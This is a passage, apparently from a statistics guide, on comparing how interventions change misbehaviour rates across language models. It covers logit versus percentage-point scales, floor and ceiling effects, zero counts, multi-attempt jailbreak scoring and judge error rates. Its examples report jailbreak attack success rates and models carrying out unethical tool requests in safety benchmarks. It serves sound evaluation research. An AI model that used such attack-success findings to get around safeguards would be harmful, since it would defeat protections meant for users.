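Comparing two p-values can mislead even when everyone agrees on the scale. If A's rate falls by 12 points and B's by 8, each with a standard error of 5, then A's effect is significant (p = 0.02) and B's is not (p = 0.11). But the 4-point difference between the effects has a standard error of 7, so it is not significant. Conversely, if A's rate falls by 8 points and B's rises by 8, with the same standard errors, neither effect is significant, but the 16-point difference between them is.

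In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, drawn at random from values below 4. This lowered the average score in seven of the eight models, with 95% intervals entirely below zero. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose score changed by −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038). But Llama-3.3-70B, one of the seven, changed by only −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001). If we treat the two estimates as independent, the interval for the difference between them runs from about −0.04 to 0.07, so the seven-of-eight count is no reason to think that the earlier score affects the smaller Llama less than the larger one. The smaller Llama does seem less affected than Claude-4.5-Sonnet, whose score fell by 0.706 (0.245 to 1.139).

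### How to support a claim of no effect

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that an effect is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest effect that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out effects below the lower margin and above the upper margin. If both tests pass at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margins, the researcher can report that any effect is smaller than the margin. B's counts of 10 and 4 would fail this test at a margin of 2 percentage points, because the estimated effect is 3 points.

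The equivalence margin has to be stated on some scale, so the scale problem returns. Suppose a much larger study, with 10,000 trials in each cell, finds that B's rate falls from 5% to 4%. The 90% interval for the fall runs from 0.5 to 1.5 points, so B passes with a margin of 2 points. But the same fall in logits, 0.23, would take model A from 40% to 34.5%, far outside that margin. With a baseline of 1%, a 2-point margin can't test the intervention's strength, because even eliminating the behaviour would lower the rate by only 1 point.

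The scale also determines how much data a researcher needs. The table gives the approximate number of trials per cell needed for an 80% chance of passing when the intervention truly has no effect.

| Margin | Baseline rate 5% | Baseline rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points either way | 2,000 | 10,300 |
| 0.2 logits either way | 9,000 | 1,800 |

Showing that an intervention does nothing is easiest in models that seldom misbehave if the effect is measured in percentage points, but hardest in those same models if it is measured in logits. An equivalence margin in percentage points suits a claim about the number of harmful answers, but a claim about B's disposition needs a margin on the scale that is supposed to represent that disposition.

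The interaction may still be removable even if B passes the test. If B's effect is within 2 points and A's is clearly larger than that, the effects differ in percentage points, but some other increasing scale could still make them equal unless B's rates lie between A's. Equivalence on one measure also doesn't establish equivalence on another. The interval for Llama-3.1-8B would pass with a margin of 0.06 on the 0-to-5 scale, yet Kapetanovic and colleagues estimate that the share of texts this model scored at 4 or higher rose by 4.2 points. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but it is also far from showing that acceptance did not change.

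A Bayes factor is another way to measure support for no effect. It divides the probability of the data if there is no effect by their probability if there is an effect of unknown size. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend this approach over p-values, which cannot support the null hypothesis, though they note that even some Bayesians hesitate to give any probability to an exact equality. The researcher has to say in advance how large an effect is likely to be if there is one, which again requires choosing a scale.

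Suppose plausible effects follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1 logit. B's counts of 10 and 4 out of 200 are then about 1.3 times as probable if the intervention has some effect as if it has none, so the nonsignificant result is very weak evidence that the intervention works. With a standard deviation of 3 logits, the same counts are about 1.5 times as probable if it has no effect. Both ratios are too close to 1 to be strong evidence either way. If B had given 100 harmful answers out of 2,000 without the intervention and 98 with it, the Bayes factor would be about 7 to 1 in favour of no effect with a standard deviation of 1 logit, but only about 2 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, because effects that small are hard to tell apart from none.

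### Compressed changes and insensitive tests

All of this assumes that the measured rate can change when the propensity does. Loftus mentions in a note that some curves have an abrupt floor at 0% or ceiling at 100%, and that his argument assumes no true rate in the experiment equals either value. At an abrupt floor, the curve linking propensity to rate is flat, so different propensities produce the same rate. Even if we knew for certain that an intervention had no effect on the rate, it could still have changed the propensity. Also, of the five usual scales, only percentage points have a finite value at 0%.

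A rate near the floor may barely change because the test compresses the change or cannot register it at all. The logistic curve predicts compression. If model B starts at 0.1% and its odds fall by the same factor as in the invented case, its rate drops to about 0.04%. A sample of 200 requests at the baseline rate would contain no harmful answers 82% of the time, but roughly 28,000 trials per cell would give a good chance of detecting the drop.

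Running more trials does not help when the test is insensitive. An automatic scorer may search for a phrase that the model never uses, or the model may be unable to operate the tools that a harmful task requires. Researchers then need a different test, which either uses prompts that elicit the behaviour more strongly or includes a check that the model could have shown the behaviour.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz et al., 2026) includes a check of this kind. The benchmark gives 30 models office tools and unethical requests, such as filtering out female job applicants, and records whether each model carries them out. Three of the models never did so in 6,480 trials each. To separate refusal from incompetence, the researchers paired 11 of the harmful requests with legitimate tasks that use the same operations. Gemini-3.1-Pro, one of the three, completed all 110 of its legitimate trials, so an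 inability to use the tools doesn't explain its record on the matching harmful requests. The check cannot show whether any intervention would make this model safer, because the rate at which it carries out harmful requests on this benchmark is already zero.

A shared floor can also create an interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that after a long enough delay people recall almost nothing, however well they learned the material, so large initial differences must shrink and produce an interaction. A strong intervention does the same to two models with different baselines. Suppose A's count goes from 80 to 0 out of 200 and B's from 10 to 0. A's interval appears to contain B's, because both end at zero. But the true treated rates could be 0.5% for A and 0.01% for B, since a count of zero would be unsurprising at either rate. B would then have the larger effect in logits, 6.3 against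 4.9. The tie at zero makes this interaction borderline as well.

The scale problem can occur even when rates are well away from the bounds. Wagenmakers and colleagues describe floor and ceiling effects as one form of it, and give response times as an example without clear bounds. In a common model of quick decisions, a slowdown from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a much larger loss in evidence quality than one from 600 to 650.

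### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

On a multiple-choice test the floor is well above zero. Loftus describes an experiment in which people looked for a digit hidden in rapidly changing arrays of letters. The analysis assumed that people who had scanned the right location gave the correct answer, and that the others guessed and were right with probability g. If s is the share who had scanned it, the rate of correct answers is

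p = s + (1 − s)g, so s = (p − g)/(1 − g).

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many answers a language model knows. In a hypothetical example, an intervention meant to remove dangerous knowledge is tested with four-option questions, so g is 25%.

| | Correct answers | Fall in logits | Estimated share known | Relative loss of known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% to 50% | 1.39 | 73% to 33% | 55% |
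| Model B | 32% to 28% | 0.19 | 9.3% to 4% | 57% |

On the raw scores, the intervention appears to work on A and hardly at all on B. But it removed about the same share of known answers in both models. The logits of the corrected shares fall by 1.70 for A and 0.90 for B, so the effect on that scale is still larger for A, but by a factor of less than 2 instead of about 7.

The correction is accurate only if it models guessing correctly. A model may prefer the first option, rule out one wrong answer without knowing the right one, or refuse some questions, and its floor then differs from 25%. The correction also magnifies sampling error, which matters most near the floor. With 1,000 questions, B's treated score of 28% has a standard error of 1.4 points, and its estimated share of known answers is 4% with a standard error of 1.9 points. At 25% the test can't detect any further loss, so a second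 intervention might appear to do nothing to B only because there was nothing left to remove.

### Counts of zero

A model can give no harmful answers in a test even if its true rate is above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in 200 independent trials is (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%. A result of 0 out of 200 is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 1.5% at the one-sided 95% level. For large samples, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound. If a model gives no harmful answers in 200 trials under either condition, its true rate might have fallen from 1.5% to 0.1%, a change of 2.7 logits, or risen by the same amount.

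The bound depends on what counts as an independent trial. For a model with no harmful actions in 6,480 trials, as in *Lumen-bench*, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.05%. But those trials are variations on 108 scenarios, in five languages and with different kinds of social pressure. Counting each scenario as a single observation supports only the much weaker conclusion that at most about 2.7% of similar scenarios would lead the model to act harmfully in any of the tested variations.

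Ratios and logits need a further decision. Suppose a model gives 2 harmful answers out of 500 without the intervention and none out of 500 with it. The estimated odds ratio is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add a small constant to each of the four counts of harmful and harmless answers:

- Adding 0.5 gives (0.5/500.5)/(2.5/498.5), or about 0.20.
- Adding 0.1 gives (0.1/500.1)/(2.1/498.1), or about 0.05.

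A model that went from 50% to 10% harmful answers has an odds ratio of 0.11. If the constant added to the counts is 0.5, the intervention appears to have worked better on that model than on the one that went from 2 harmful answers to 0. If the constant is 0.1, the order reverses. The constant decides the comparison because two harmful answers give almost no information about the size of the effect in the second model. If the intervention did nothing, both would still fall in the untreated half about one time in four. An exact calculation that takes the total of two harmful answers as given puts the one-sided 95% upper limit for the odds ratio at about 3.5, so the intervention may have made the second model worse.

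Reporting the raw counts and an exact interval avoids this problem. If a constant is necessary, the researcher can repeat the comparison with several values and report whether the ranking changes.

### Leaving out models with no events

In a logistic regression, a count of zero can leave a coefficient without a finite estimate, a problem called separation. Bonás and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to harmful actions, with a separate baseline for each model. If a model has no harmful actions, the fit keeps improving as that model's baseline in logits goes towards minus infinity. They therefore dropped the three models with no harmful actions, leaving 27 models and 174,928 trials. The estimated odds of a harmful action were 11.5 times as high (95% interval 6.5 to 20.1) with a neutral system prompt as with one that tells the model to refuse unethical requests.

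Dropping the three models does not bias this odds ratio. A model that never misbehaves under either prompt provides no information about the ratio, so keeping it would have produced the same estimate. But the estimate describes only models that sometimes misbehave. We can't infer from it that the ethical prompt would reduce the other three models' odds of misbehaving by the same factor, or that it would have no effect on them.

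Omitting the three models does change the average effect in percentage points. Over all 30 models, the harmful-action rate was 13.64% with the neutral prompt and 2.76% with the ethical one, a gap of 10.9 points. The three dropped models each have a gap of zero, so the average over the other 27 is about 12.1 points. An analyst who drops models because the logit requires it, and then converts the result back to percentage points, will overstate the average effect.

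To compare languages, Bonás and colleagues kept all 30 models and tested whether each model's harmful-action rate tended to be higher in another language than in English. This test can handle zeros, but a model at 0% in both languages counts as a tie and gives no information about direction. With the ethical prompt, 10 models had a higher rate in Spanish than in English, 8 had a lower rate and 12 tied, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.37). With the neutral prompt, 22 were higher in Spanish, 4 were lower and 4 tied (p = 0.003).

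A floor under the ethical prompt plausibly explains the contrast, since many models that differ between languages under the neutral prompt could have been at zero under the ethical one. But it can't fully explain the results, because Portuguese shows the reverse, with a significant difference under the ethical prompt (p = 0.007) and no significant difference under the neutral one (p = 0.18). Comparing two p-values also doesn't test whether the language gap depends on the prompt. For the six most expensive models, the researchers found too many ties for an informative test under the ethical prompt, and they rightly treat their comparison of price groups as descriptive.

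### Refitting without the saturated results

Researchers who suspect a ceiling effect often rerun the analysis without the results near the ceiling. Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, a study of capability that tested models on school mathematics problems in 15 languages. They found that larger models had a smaller gap between languages with a lot of web text and languages with little. In their logistic regression, one standard deviation more web text raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.77 in a model of average size. Each standard deviation increase in model size, a factor of about 3.6, reduced that advantage by 0.265.

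A ceiling could produce the same pattern, because a model that already solves nearly every problem in English can improve only in other languages. About a quarter of the model-language combinations scored above 90%. The researchers refitted the regression on three smaller sets of results. A model counts as two if they ran it both with and without extended reasoning.

| Results kept | Models | Combinations above 90% | Interaction of web text and model size |
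|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 171 | −0.265 |
| Only combinations at 90% or below | 45 | 0 | −0.245 |
| Only models below 95% in English | 29 | 12 | −0.205 |
| Only models below 90% in English | 20 | 0 | −0.188 |

Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that the ceiling accounts for a quarter to a third of the original estimate and that the rest is genuine. The interaction clearly remains after the check, but it is harder to tell why it shrank. Removing only the saturated combinations barely changed the estimate. The larger drop came from removing more than half of the models, and the 20 that remained differ from the others in more than their distance from the ceiling. Only two of them have more than 13 billion parameters. One of these, Apertus-70B, solved 23% of the problems in English and averaged 59% in the other languages. A very large model that does worst in the language with the most web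 text makes the interaction more negative, so part of the −0.188 may come from this one model.

Removing individual combinations has a different flaw, which the researchers acknowledge, in that it selects results by the outcome under study. Large models in languages with a lot of web text stay in the analysis only if they scored lower than expected. This makes web text seem less useful to large models, the same pattern the check is meant to rule out. Filtering on something other than the analysed scores, such as results on a separate set of problems, would avoid this.

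Extended reasoning also narrowed the gap between languages in the full data, but this effect moved towards zero among the 20 weaker models. Only three of those models had been run both with and without extended reasoning, and Enevoldsen and colleagues don't interpret the change, which they call an absence of evidence. It doesn't show that reasoning narrows the gap only in strong models.

The logit scale already allows for compression near 100%, so a ceiling biases these results only if the highest attainable score is below 100%, for example because a model sometimes formats a correct answer wrongly. The size of this limit can change which language shows the larger gain. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5 scored 97.5% in English with 4 billion parameters and 98.0% with 27 billion. In Marathi, it scored 66.2% and 90.2%. The gains are 0.23 logits in English and 1.55 in Marathi. If the highest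 attainable score were 98.5% in both languages, dividing each score by this limit before taking the logit would raise the English gain to 0.70. With a limit of 98.1%, the English gain would be 1.80 and the Marathi gain 1.70. The half-point difference in English comes from about 10 of 2,000 answers, which is too few for any regression to determine whether the larger model improved more in English or in Marathi.

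### Testing whether a ceiling explains the effect

One can also keep all the results and test whether the effect depends on the distance from the ceiling. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran this test because many texts scored near the maximum of 5, where scores can only move down. If the ceiling caused the drop that followed a low earlier score, the drop should be larger for texts with baseline scores closer to 5.

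Before adjustment, the drop was smaller by 0.21 for each point of distance from the ceiling (95% interval 0.01 to 0.41). After the researchers adjusted for the model and the type of text, the estimate was 0.30, but its interval of −0.05 to 0.65 included zero. Among the 60 combinations of model and text with an average baseline between 3.0 and 4.5, the score fell in 50, by 0.23 on average (0.10 to 0.34), almost the same as the average of 0.25 over all models and texts.

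They conclude that the ceiling alone does not explain the effect, and the 60 combinations support this well because scores in that range could move in both directions. The regression is weaker evidence because its interval is consistent with the ceiling having no influence or a considerable one, so the ceiling may still make some of the drops larger. The analysis also addresses whether the effect exists, not why it varies between models. A judge that gives nearly every text the same score could seem unaffected by the earlier score for the same reason that a model at 0% seems unaffected by a safety instruction.

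A smaller experiment in the same study shows how this could happen. The researchers measured the probability that three Llama models would write the digit 4 as the score for a selected text. When they added the earlier score to the prompt, this probability fell from 99.5% to 97.7% in Llama-3.2-3B, a change of less than 2 percentage points but 1.5 logits. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probability rounded to 1.000 both with and without the earlier score. That rounding would hide a fall from 99.999% to 99.96%, which is a change of 3.7 logits and would make a score other than 4 about 40 times as likely.

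## How scoring and averaging change the scale

A scoring procedure turns a model's answers into a rate before anyone computes a logit. This involves choosing how many attempts each prompt gets, which answers count as the behaviour, and how to combine the prompts into one figure. Some of these choices amount to a change of scale, but others distort two models' rates in different ways, which no change of scale can undo.

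Researchers have studied the problem most closely for the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that an attack obtained the harmful behaviour. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two such rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would fail the first requirement, however many patients it enrolled.

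They found the same fault in published work. Huang and colleagues had reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%, both on the same Llama 2 model. But they drew 392 answers to each request with their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while they drew only one answer with the older method.

### Success in at least one of many attempts

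If one attempt at a prompt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When all prompts share the same p, this probability increases with p, so scoring by whether any of K attempts succeeds changes the scale. In the invented example below, an intervention lowers the one-attempt success rate from 5% to 2% in model A and from 20% to 8% in model B.

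| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B | Larger fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% to 2%: fall of 3 | 20% to 8%: fall of 12 | B |
| 10 | 40.1% to 18.3%: fall of 21.8 | 89.3% to 56.6%: fall of 32.7 | B |
| 50 | 92.3% to 63.6%: fall of 28.7 | 100.0% to 98.5%: fall of 1.5 | A |

The ranking switches at 15 attempts. A researcher who allowed 10 would report that the intervention works better on B, and one who allowed 50 would report that it hardly works on B.

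The number of attempts also changes the comparison when effects are measured as ratios or logits. With one attempt, the intervention cuts the rate by 60% in both models, but with 50 attempts it cuts A's by 31% and B's by 1.5%. In logits, the falls are 0.95 for A and 1.06 for B with one attempt, and 1.93 and 7.00 with 50. At 50 attempts, A therefore changes much more in percentage points, but B changes much more in logits.

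The complementary log-log scale is the exception. On this scale, allowing K attempts instead of one adds ln K to both the baseline and treated values. Subtracting the baseline value from the treated value cancels ln K, so the effect is the same for every K. In the example, it is −0.93 for A and −0.98 for B.

The constant cancels only if the baseline and the treated condition get the same number of attempts. If one condition gets 392 attempts and the other gets one, ln 392 (5.97) remains in the difference even if the two conditions are otherwise identical.

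### Attempts at prompts with different rates

All of this assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success, but real prompts differ a great deal. To measure how much this matters, Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B Chat 100 harmful requests under 49 decoding configurations (settings that control how randomly a model picks its next word) and drew 49 answers per request in each configuration. The share of single answers that succeeded stayed near 20% in most configurations and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures, the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose steadily as the settings became more random.

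At higher temperatures, many requests that had often succeeded did so less often, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled in the one-answer average but not over 49 answers, because a small chance matters much more with 49 attempts. For the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the one-answer rate also rose more clearly, so the flat average was found in only one model.

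For unlike prompts, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out, the K-attempt rate is

1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ,

where pᵢ is the one-attempt rate of prompt i. The average rate alone does not determine this number. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20% for any number of attempts. If each of the 100 succeeds one time in five, 49 attempts will break nearly all of them.

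Multi-attempt scoring can therefore reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose that without an intervention, 40% of prompts succeed half the time and the rest never succeed, while with it, every prompt succeeds 10% of the time. The intervention then lowers the one-attempt rate from 20% to 10% but raises the 50-attempt rate from 40% to 99.5%. No increasing function of the one-attempt rate could turn a fall into a rise, so multi-attempt scoring is a different measurement here, though it only changes the scale when prompts are identical. The rule that an interaction is nonremovable when one interval contains another applies to each measurement separately, so a conclusion about one-attempt rates does not carry over to 50-attempt rates.

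In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), one attack on the model Vicuna succeeded on 32% of 50 requests with one answer each and on 66% with five. If every request had the same 32% success rate, five independent answers should have given about 85%. The lower result is consistent with success rates that vary between requests, although with 50 requests the shortfall is only about two standard errors.

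How fast the K-attempt rate grows depends mainly on the prompts with one-attempt rates near zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average K-attempt rate approaches 100% along a power law exactly when the distribution of one-attempt rates follows a power law near zero. The share of prompts still unbroken then shrinks in proportion to K^(−α), where α is larger when fewer prompts have rates near zero. Doubling the attempts halves the unbroken share if α = 1, but reduces it by only 29% if α = 0.5. Extra attempts no longer add the same constant on the complementary log-log scale, so comparisons on that scale now depend on the choice of K, and two models with different α can switch rank as K grows.

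### Where the judge draws the line

Many judges give a graded score, which researchers then convert to success or failure using a cutoff. Nguyen and colleagues used the published StrongREJECT criteria, under which a refusal scores 0 and any other answer scores (s + c − 2)/8, where s and c are ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific and how convincing the answer is. They counted scores above 0.5 as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges, had people grade answers from 1 to 5 and treated 3 and above as harmful. Level 3 is partial compliance with heavy caveats, so a cutoff of 4 would also have been reasonable.

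In the threshold account of logit and probit, subtracting the baseline from the treated value removes the cutoff c only on the scale that matches the noise distribution. Suppose the noise is logistic and, under a strict cutoff, the rate falls from 60% to 40% in model A and from 20% to 10% in model B. Both falls are 0.81 logits. If a more lenient cutoff applied to the same answers raises all four rates by 2 logits, the rate falls from 91.7% to 83.1% in A and from 64.9% to 45.1% in B. In percentage points, A has the larger fall under the strict cutoff (20 against 10), but B has the larger fall under the lenient one (19.8 against 8.6).

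### Judges that make mistakes

Judges also mislabel answers. Let t be the true rate of the behaviour, TPR the judge's true positive rate (the share of real cases that it flags) and FPR its false positive rate (the share of innocent answers that it flags). The judge flags a share TPR of the true cases and a share FPR of the rest, so the expected measured rate is

m = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × t.

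Now subtract the baseline from the treated rate. If the judge makes the same errors in both conditions, the first term cancels:

m₁ − m₀ = (TPR − FPR) × (t₁ − t₀).

The expected measured effect in percentage points is the true effect times Youden's J, which is the judge's true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR). J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags answers at random.

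If J and FPR are the same for both models, the judge applies one more increasing transformation to all four rates. In percentage points, this shrinks both effects by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. On the other scales it can distort the comparison considerably, because false positives set a floor under the measured rates. Suppose model A goes from 40% to 20% and model B from 5% to 1.94%, so that both fall by 0.98 logits. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% for both models would report 42% to 26% for A and 14% to 11.6% for B. The measured falls are 0.72 and 0.22 logits, so the tie becomes a roughly threefold difference.

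Small false positive rates matter more when a prompt gets many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, independently each time, would count 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts even if the model never misbehaved. No intervention could bring the measured rate below that. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the minimum would be 4.9%.

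Their own data suggest that such errors are common. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% when scored with a list of refusal phrases, which counts any answer containing none of them as a success. It was 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with the StrongREJECT criteria applied by the model Qwen3, and about 42% by one author's informal reading. With a single answer per request, all three automatic methods gave 0%.

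### Errors that differ by model

The comparison between models is in more trouble when J differs. Suppose the true rate falls from 50% to 30% in both models.

| | TPR | FPR | J | Measured rates | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 5% | 0.8 | 45% to 29% | 16 points |
| Model B | 65% | 15% | 0.5 | 40% to 30% | 10 points |

The same true drop of 20 points is measured as 16 in model A and 10 in model B. A's measured interval contains B's, so the difference will appear on every increasing scale. The judge has therefore produced a nonremovable interaction, even though the two models behave identically.

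No single transformation can repair this. A measured 40% in model B corresponds to a true rate of 50%, while a measured 40% in model A would correspond to 43.75%. A function applied to the measured rate has only the 40% to go on and can return only one value for it. The repair has to use a different formula for each model, with that model's own error rates:

t = (m − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

The correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests is a special case in which the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is the chance of guessing correctly.

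A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce misleading rates. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This implies a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second, so J is 0.6 for both. Baselines measured this way would be misleading, but an intervention that lowered both true rates to 30% would appear as a 12-point fall in each. J is therefore the figure to check for claims about effects in percentage points.

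*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) provides evidence that J differs between models. Fiedler used benchmark questions with known answers, removed the final answer from each model's response, and had a judge model say whether the remaining reasoning led to the correct one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B, and the 95% interval for the difference (0.13 to 0.46) excludes zero. A true change of 20 points would appear as 7.6 points in Qwen and 1.9 in Gemma. On mathematics questions, the same judge had J values of 0.52 and 0.40, and the interval for the difference included zero.

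The evidence on harmful content is more worrying but harder to interpret. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers to direct requests, one widely used judge was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma. J on a balanced sample is twice the accuracy minus 1, so it was −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. A negative J would make a true fall look like a rise. J would probably be higher over all answers, because people labelled only those that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right.

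The choice of judge can even decide whether there is an interaction to explain. An attack is an intervention on the prompt, and Nguyen and colleagues report rates with and without each of eight attacks under three scoring methods. For the attack called DeepInception, with one answer per request, they found:

| Scoring method | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% to 48% | 30% to 78% |
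| Trained classifier | 0% to 0% | 4% to 0% |
| StrongREJECT criteria | 0% to 30% | 24% to 32% |

In percentage points, the attack has the same effect on both models under the first method, no effect on either under the second, and almost four times as large an effect on Llama 2 as on the other model under the third. The last gap is 22 points with a standard error of about 11, so it could be partly chance. The methods also measure slightly different things, since an answer can avoid every refusal phrase and still be useless. Nguyen and colleagues rightly say that disagreement between judges does not show which one is wrong.

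### What a correction needs

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose estimating the two error rates from answers that people have also labelled, then applying the formula above. They prove that the correction stays valid when the tested answers differ from the labelled ones, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If that condition held, researchers could label one model's answers and reuse the error rates for every other model.

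Fiedler tested this shortcut. On the biology questions, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw judge scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The correction increased the error, and its interval excluded the true difference. Dividing by J enlarges any remaining mismatch between the models.

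Using separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead because Gemma's J was so close to zero. A method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to make the estimate more precise got the direction right. It estimated a lead of 14.9 points, but its interval (5.9 to 23.7) still excluded the true difference. When J is near zero, the judge's labels contain very little information about the true rate, so it makes sense to find a better judge or label more answers by hand.

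The derivation assumed that the judge's error rates are the same before and after the intervention, but an instruction that changes how a model refuses may change how often the judge misreads its refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe responses for a harmful one, but seldom made this mistake with other models. If an added instruction replaced such responses with plain refusals and the FPR fell from 10% to 2%, a model that never misbehaves would appear to improve by 8 percentage points. To rule this out, researchers need labelled answers from all four cells.

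### Averages over unlike prompts

Even with a perfect judge and one attempt per prompt, the average can hide what happened on individual prompts. Suppose every prompt in model A has a rate of 50%. In model B, half the prompts have a rate of 1.8% (a logit of −4) and the other half have a rate of 98.2% (a logit of +4), so both models average 50%. An intervention then lowers the logit of every prompt in both models by 1.

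| | Rates of single prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% to 26.9% | 50% to 26.9% |
| Model B, low half | 1.8% to 0.7% | |
| Model B, high half | 98.2% to 95.3% | |
| Model B, all prompts | | 50% to 48.0% |

A's average falls by 23 points and B's by 2, even though the shifts on the individual prompts are identical by construction. The baselines match and A's treated rate is far lower, so A has the larger effect on every increasing scale. (If A's prompts started at 52% instead, the range between A's baseline and treated rates would strictly contain B's.)

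A short calculation shows what went wrong. For a small shift, a prompt with rate p changes by p(1 − p) per logit. Averaged over prompts, this is

m(1 − m) − V,

where m is the average rate and V the variance of the prompts' rates around it. In model A, V is zero and the slope is 0.25. In model B, V is 0.232 and the slope is 0.018. Taking the logit of the average does not help, since B's average falls by only 0.08 logits. The more the prompts differ, the smaller the same shift looks.

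Medical statisticians meet this problem when they carry a treatment effect from one group of patients to another. In *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem*, Chandler and Ishak (2026) distinguish conditional effects, which transform each patient's expected outcome before averaging, from marginal effects, which average first and transform afterwards. The order matters for odds ratios, and the marginal effect generally changes with the mix of patients. With percentage points and ratios of rates, an effect that is the same for every prompt is also the effect on the average, whatever the mix. For example, an intervention that multiplies every prompt's rate by 0.4 also multiplies the average rate by 0.4.

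Benchmarks can add to the spread by accident. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten "harmful" prompts on political activities from a published test set and found one whose answer would clearly break the policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly permissible. A model that properly answers the permissible prompts has an answer rate near 100% on them, which a safety instruction should not change. Including them raises the baseline and dilutes the effect, and may do so more in one model than in another.

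Equal averages can also mislead. If B's average had also fallen from 50% to 26.9%, every prompt in B would have had to shift by about 3.85 logits, nearly four times as much as in A. Containment therefore settles a claim about average rates on a given set of prompts, but four averages cannot show whether the intervention shifts one model's response to a given prompt more than another's.

### Estimating the shift on each prompt

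To recover the shift, researchers need a model of the separate prompts. The simplest gives each prompt its own baseline logit in each language model and lets the intervention add the same amount d to all of them:

logit of treated rate on prompt i = logit of baseline rate on prompt i + d.

One can estimate d without knowing any of the baselines. Run each prompt once with the intervention and once without, and count the prompts on which the outcome switches. If a prompt has baseline odds o and treated odds ro, where r = eᵈ, then

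- the chance of switching from harmful to harmless is o/(1 + o) × 1/(1 + ro), and
- the chance of switching from harmless to harmful is 1/(1 + o) × ro/(1 + ro).

Dividing the probability of switching to harmful by the probability of switching to harmless gives r, whatever the value of o. The ratio is the same for easy and hard prompts, so mixing them doesn't change it. With 1,000 prompts in the example above, the expected number of switches is about 366 to harmless and 134 to harmful in model A, and 32 and 12 in model B. Before rounding, both ratios are 0.368, or e⁻¹, so the apparent interaction disappears.

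B's odds ratio is less precise, though, because only prompts that switch contribute to the estimate, and B has few of them. Its 95% interval would run from about 0.19 to 0.72, compared with 0.30 to 0.45 for A.

The result also depends on assumptions that the data may not support. For a given prompt, the answers must be random and independent. If a model always gives its most probable answer, each prompt's rate is either 0% or 100%, and there is no finite logit to shift. The shift must also be the same on every prompt. Otherwise the estimate is a weighted average that gives more weight to prompts with middling rates. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the discriminations of safety test items vary about tenfold, which makes a uniform shift doubtful. The logistic shape is also an assumption. A probit model of the same prompts would define a different shift and could give a different answer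 about which language model changed more.

Other item-level models describe how success rates vary across prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models each prompt's unknown success rate with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to predict success over many attempts. These predictions depend heavily on the spread of the rates. A beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8 and one with parameters 0.2 and 0.8 both have an average of 20%, but over 49 attempts the first predicts at least one success on 98% of prompts and the second on 61%.

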